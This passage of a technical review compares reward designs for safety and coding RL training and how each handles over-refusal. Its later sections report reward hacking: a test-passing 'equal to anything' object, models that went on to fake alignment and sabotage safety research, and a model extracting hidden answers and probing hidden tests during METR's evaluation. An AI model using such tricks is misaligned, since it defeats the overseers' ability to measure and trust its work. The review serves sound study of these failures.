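| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 48.1% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
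| | Pass/fail only | 70.5% | 66.4% | 95.2% |
| | Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 82.4% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 48.8% | 48.0% | 96.4% |
| | Pass/fail only | 87.8% | 74.2% | 91.2% |
| | Self-ReSET | 94.6% | 87.7% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% |
| | Pass/fail only | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% |
| | Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% |

Training with the pass/fail reward made every model much safer without making it refuse requests indiscriminately. After Self-ReSET, the models refused only 1.6% to 3.6% of the XSTest requests, whereas the first model refused 26% after supervised training on STAR-1, a set of about 2,000 examples of safe reasoning. The recovery practice probably produced much of the extra safety, because the runs with only the pass/fail reward made twice as many passes over the training prompts and still did worse.

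These results are also fairly independent of the training signal. Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards, while Llama Guard 3 judged safety in the tests and GPT-4o identified refusals.

However, the rule gives the full reward to a wrong or empty answer to a harmless prompt if the classifier doesn't label it a refusal. Mathematics scores stayed close to their starting values, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the quality of ordinary open-ended answers.

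The gains also varied by type of attack. On H-CoT, which hides harmful intent in reasoning that looks innocent, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time after Self-ReSET, compared with 3% and 1% after training with the pass/fail reward alone.

### A gate on safety

Orme and colleagues multiply usefulness by safety so that both count, and their gate sets the reward to zero if a critical safety score is below the cut-off. With a perfect safety score, a response of quality 0.95 earns a reward of 0.74, and one of quality 0.6 earns 0.05. A refusal therefore earns a high reward only if the evaluator also gives it a high quality score.

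The method was tested on four small chatbots, two of them deliberately uncensored, with 50 prompts from each of 12 harm categories. The average score was 0.305 without the agent that adjusts the chatbots' instructions and 0.818 with it. The best fixed strategy, which always adds the full history of earlier attempts to the instructions, reached 0.807.

The agent's lead over that strategy is too small to mean much. When Orme and colleagues reran the agent on a subset of prompts, its scores on individual chatbots differed from the first results by 0.07 to 0.11. The agent did need fewer attempts per prompt, about 3.7 on average, compared with 4.5 to 5.2 for most fixed strategies.

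The evidence for the gate is weaker still. The experiment had no run without it, and the reported score omits it, so a high average could include responses that failed a critical check. All 600 test prompts came from harm categories, so the test could not detect needless refusals of ordinary requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash provided both the rewards and the final scores, so a model that learned to exploit its systematic errors would appear to have improved.

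### Two budgets instead of one cut-off

A designer may want to state acceptable rates directly, for example that the model helps with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuses at most 10% of harmless ones. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, with these two limits. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model scored each answer with three probabilities: p_h that it gives real help with a harmful request, p_r that it refuses, and p_f that it usefully addresses the request. The base reward is

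- 1 − p_h for a harmful prompt, and
- 0.65 p_f + 0.35(1 − p_r) for a harmless one.

Two multipliers of the kind used in Safe RLHF add penalties when the average of p_h or p_r exceeds its limit. Because the limits apply only to averages, no single answer passes or fails, and the reward stays graded.

The obvious version of this method failed for two reasons. One was that the scorer ranked answers well but overestimated how often the model refused. On held-out answers to harmless training prompts, its average refusal probability was 18%, while the labelled rate was 2%. If that 16-point error persisted, the estimate would stay above the 10% limit even if the model never refused. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to comply, which worked against the limit on harm. More generally, if a scorer overestimates the rate by b and the multiplier settles, the true rate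 ends at the limit minus b.

GRPO's normalisation caused the other failure. On a harmful prompt, the reward with its penalty is 1 − (1 + λ)p_h, where λ is the multiplier. If four answers have harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their rewards run from 0.9 down to 0.6 with λ = 0, and from 0.5 down to −1 with λ = 4. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases, so no increase in λ changes the update.

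Han fixed the second problem by normalising the reward and the penalty separately and applying the multiplier afterwards. To address the first, Han used about 200 labelled answers for each question to fit a correction that converts the scorer's probabilities into realistic rates. The correction is a step function, so it gives many different answers the same value. Han therefore used it only for the penalties and the running averages, and kept the raw scores in the base reward. In a test with a different scorer, applying the correction to the base reward as well raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.7% to 7.0%.

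In this table, the results for trained models are averages over three runs. HADES, a set of attacks hidden in images, was not used in training.

| Method | Harmful answers, main tests | Harmful answers, HADES | Refusals of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.1% | 48.4% | 3.0% |
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, raw scores | 7.6% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 12.8% | 4.0% |
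| Safety instruction, no training | 5.0% | 12.4% | 25% |

The correction reduced harm in every run. Needless refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, but this is a difference of about three in 100 harmless requests, too few for a firm conclusion, and the rate was at most 2% on a larger set of 400. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm as much as the training did, but the model then refused a quarter of the 100 harmless requests and 7.3% of the larger set, a difference that measuring harm alone would have missed.

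The 10% limit applies to the scorer's average on the training prompts, without the statistical test that HC-RLHF runs before release. It does not guarantee that the rate will stay within 10% on new prompts, and on HADES the rate was 12.8%.

The judge in these tests, Qwen3.8-Max, never supplied a reward, but Han used its labels to fit the correction, which could have given the correction an advantage. To check, Han fitted the correction on another model's labels. In a version of the method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, this raised harm only from 6.1% to 6.6%, so the choice of labels made little difference. A human who labelled 200 answers agreed well with the judge overall, but the judge flagged only 72% of the answers that the human considered harmful.

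### Choosing the cut-off

A classifier's cut-off determines which kind of error is more common. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and an answer passes if its probability of harm is below the cut-off. These numbers are invented:

| Cut-off | False passes among 100 harmful answers | False alarms among 900 harmless answers | Harmful share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
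| 0.2 | 3 | 135 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 9 | 2.7% |

If a false pass is as bad as five false alarms, the weighted error totals are 150, 86 and 134, so 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds. If it is as bad as twenty, the totals are 195, 236 and 509, and 0.2 is best. During training, false alarms also make refusals relatively more rewarding. Optimisation against a fixed classifier can also favour outputs that it misclassifies, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards.

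The best setting also depends on whose definition of harm the designer adopts. Qwen3Guard labels some cases controversial, and users can choose to treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts with permissive labels, the 4-billion-parameter classifier's F1 score was 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it was 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode.

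Zhang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in the classifier that checks reasoning. It reports a problem only if several consecutive tokens get a label other than safe. They compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's on 2,935 beginnings of reasoning:

| Consecutive tokens required | False alarms | Missed unsafe beginnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 904 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 92 | 942 | 94.8% |
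| 4 | 88 | 949 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 81 | 990 | 95.2% |

With two tokens required, the classifier flagged roughly 30% of the safe beginnings and missed 35% of the unsafe ones. Its precision was still 94.2% because most of the beginnings were unsafe. The figures imply about 2,590 unsafe beginnings and only about 340 safe ones. Zhang and colleagues take the precision as evidence that false alarms are rare, but it would be only about 68% on a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe beginnings.

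These errors do limited damage in Self-ReSET, where a false alarm only makes the model practise on a safe beginning. The same error rate would be much more serious if the classifier were used to reward the reasoning itself.

### How much safety is enough

Raising a classifier's safety score beyond a certain point may not make answers safer. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier's safety scores, which range from −1 to 1, with GPT-4's ratings of the same responses. The share of responses that GPT-4 rated safe rose steeply up to the cut-off score of 0 and levelled off at about 90% above it.

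SafeThink uses this score to steer a trained model while it answers, not to train it. When the score of the reasoning falls below 0, SafeThink rejects the latest step and inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely". With Llama Guard 3 as the classifier and GPT-4 as the judge, this reduced the success rate of a standard set of attacks on one model, LlamaV-o1, from 63.3% to 5.7%. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems hardly changed.

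Above a certain score, GPT-4 judged higher-scoring answers to be no safer, so Ghosal and colleagues argue that a system should keep safety above a threshold instead of maximising it. For training, this is a reason not to reward a higher score once an answer has passed the threshold. A graded reward would keep pushing answers towards the top of the scale, where refusals are likely to be.

A pass/fail reward removes only part of that pressure. It gives no extra credit for scoring above the threshold, but training still maximises the share of answers that pass. If a careful, helpful answer passes 95% of the time and a refusal always passes, the refusal still earns more reward on average, which is why the safety-only Qwen run collapsed despite its pass/fail reward. Han's limits come closer to removing the pressure entirely, because their penalties disappear once the average is low enough, although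 the base reward still favours lower harm.

The remaining 10% are responses that the classifier accepts and GPT-4 does not. Some may be GPT-4's mistakes, and the rest are false passes. Since the share that GPT-4 also accepts stays near 90% as the score rises, a stricter cut-off would reject more responses without making the accepted ones much safer.

Training with a pass/fail reward probably would not remove these false passes either. By the earlier calculation, the ideal optimum under a KL penalty keeps accepted answers in their starting proportions, so about one in ten would still be unsafe if GPT-4's judgments are correct. Reducing that share requires information missing from the score, such as human labels for a sample of accepted answers or scores from a second classifier with different weaknesses.

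## What developers report from training and testing

Developers of commercial models also publish accounts of how they trained and tested them. These models are far larger than those in most experiments, but a typical account describes one training run, without a second run that differs only in the reward, so it can show that something happened but seldom why. Even the developer may not know the cause. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and hypothesized that changes in the training environments were responsible.

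### Llama 2: a switch at 0.15

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early production reward with an explicit cut-off. Meta trained two reward models for its chat model, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1. The developers also tagged prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. The reward for an answer was

- the safety score, if the prompt had a tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and
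- the helpfulness score otherwise.

These invented scores show where the combined reward jumps:

| Prompt | Helpfulness score | Reward at safety 0.14 | Reward at safety 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Untagged | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Untagged | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

On tagged prompts, the reward has no jump because the safety score applies throughout. On untagged prompts, the reward switches from the safety score to the helpfulness score when the safety score reaches 0.15, and the size of the jump depends on how helpful the answer is. A very unhelpful answer earns less if it is just safe enough to cross that threshold than if it falls just short. The developers then rescaled the reward, which changes the size of the jump but doesn't remove it.

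Below the cut-off, the reward still rises with the safety score, so failing answers don't all receive the same reward. On untagged prompts, increasing the safety score above the cut-off doesn't raise the reward. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so the model isn't penalized for refusing unnecessarily.

At a threshold of 0.15, the safety model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. For every 100 unsafe answers, it caught 55, missed 45, and wrongly flagged about seven safe ones. If the same rates held on untagged prompts, training would have scored almost half of the unsafe answers on helpfulness alone. The tags limited this problem, because on tagged prompts the safety score still counted above 0.15. These error rates don't show how the jump at 0.15 affected the trained model.

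### DeepSeek-R1: rules for reasoning, learned scores elsewhere

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. For the first reward, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against test cases. The second, which has equal weight, checks that the reasoning sits between the right markers. DeepSeek's developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

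The rules were enough to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version without any supervised examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting accuracy matters because the model's pass rate was never close to zero. If every training question had a pass rate of 15.6%, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers would contain no correct one. The true share was probably higher because real questions vary in difficulty.

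For safety, the developers collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. The labels are binary, but the reward formula uses the reward model's output directly, as *ThinkSafe* does. As with Llama 2's tagged prompts, each answer receives only the safety reward or only the helpfulness reward, depending on which set its query belongs to.

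DeepSeek's final training stage lasted 1,700 steps and used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the designers want. This is practical evidence against training on a learned score for too long. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because DeepSeek's rules both give pass-or-fail verdicts and check answers against something fixed, while its reward models do neither. A neural judge that returned only pass or fail could still make systematic errors for the policy to exploit.

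### OpenAI's move to safe-completions

OpenAI's earlier safety training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the resulting boundary could be brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

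For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to

r = h · s,

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing. Borderline violations get intermediate values. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so a good refusal can earn much more than a curt one.

The product can also give a mild violation a higher reward than full compliance, which a strict gate would not do. For example, an answer with h = 1 and s = 0.8 earns 0.8, while a fully compliant answer with h = 0.7 earns 0.7.

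Yuan and colleagues are an exception to the lack of control runs. Besides comparing o3 with GPT-5, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

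| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures also became milder. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think this drop consists mostly of less severe failures. The tradeoff in the product reward would predict this, but they did not test that explanation.

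The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. The scale accounts for part of the gain. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model trained to add advice gains a point without giving the user anything they asked for. The human reviewers did not use that scale, so their preference for safe-completions is better evidence.

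Comparing the controlled pair still doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's shape. The safe-completion version also learned from different examples, which taught it to choose among a direct answer, a partial one and a refusal with alternatives. Some or all of the benefit could come from those examples or from rewarding indirect help, rather than from grading safety on a scale.

Safety and helpfulness still conflict. Microsoft AI (2026) names balancing the two as a key technical challenge in developing its MAI-Thinking-1 model.

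### Coding tests that give the wrong verdict

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a program passes only if it passes every test for the problem. This is the strictest possible cut-off on the share of tests passed, so one bad test can reverse the verdict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

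- In 49, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 26, the tests covered extra functions. One description covers a single bug, while the tests check the fixes for three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and a broken test is one reason a capable model might fail. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the total share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems. Choosing problems this way favours tests that reject correct programs over tests that accept bad ones, which are more likely to be among the problems that o3 solved every time.

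A model could pass some of the faulty tests with knowledge from outside the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In the reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description did not.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

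This audit also looked for false passes. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and copying others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

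Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, and neither audit examined the tests that OpenAI uses as training rewards. Where developers build training tasks the same way, from public code and the tests that came with it, it is reasonable to infer that the training tests have similar faults, but the error rates could be quite different.

Suppose a training test required a hidden function name, and 60% of a model's programs fixed the bug but only 5% also guessed the name. In a large GRPO group, that 5% would get an advantage of 4.4, while the other correct programs would get −0.23, the same as the wrong ones. The update would mainly teach the model to guess or remember names.

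Rewarding the share of tests passed would help in some of these cases. A program that fixes only the one bug described could earn partial credit, if the tests for the three bugs count separately. Partial credit wouldn't help with get_annotation, because the missing name stops the whole test file from loading.

### Models that exploit the grader

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in coding environments from its production training. The researchers taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real environments they knew to be vulnerable. One hack returns an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, so every comparison in the tests succeeds.

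The model learned to use the hacks and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to them. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage safety research, including code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Preventing the hacks or broadening the safety training helped. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable also helped. The model still hacked, but it largely stopped misbehaving in other situations.

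This study compared training conditions, so it gives evidence that learning to hack can cause wider misbehaviour. It doesn't show that the threshold caused the hacking, because it didn't compare pass/fail and graded rewards in the same environments. An object that equals everything passes all the tests, so it would also get full marks from a reward based on the share of tests passed. The results also suggest that the form of the reward can't fully explain the wider misbehaviour, since the same kind of reward and the same hacks led to much less of it under permissive instructions.

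METR (2026), an independent evaluator, met similar behaviour in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

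| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's attempts are the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts doesn't produce a reliable estimate, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

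The wide range shows how much the result of a pass/fail evaluation can depend on how false passes are counted. It doesn't show why the model cheats, since METR tested a finished model and did not compare versions trained with different rewards. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect the cheating rate. A graded test would have the same weakness, because a model that finds the expected answer can get the top score on that too. METR was also not fully independent. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

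Models may also be learning to think about graders in general. In a study of o3 and later models, OpenAI found that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen increased during some of the capabilities training. Another OpenAI post cites further examples of explicit reasoning about what the grader will reward, from 2026 system cards for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR found much of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct because it was fairly overt, and warns that a later model with fewer visible problems might only have learned to evade detection.
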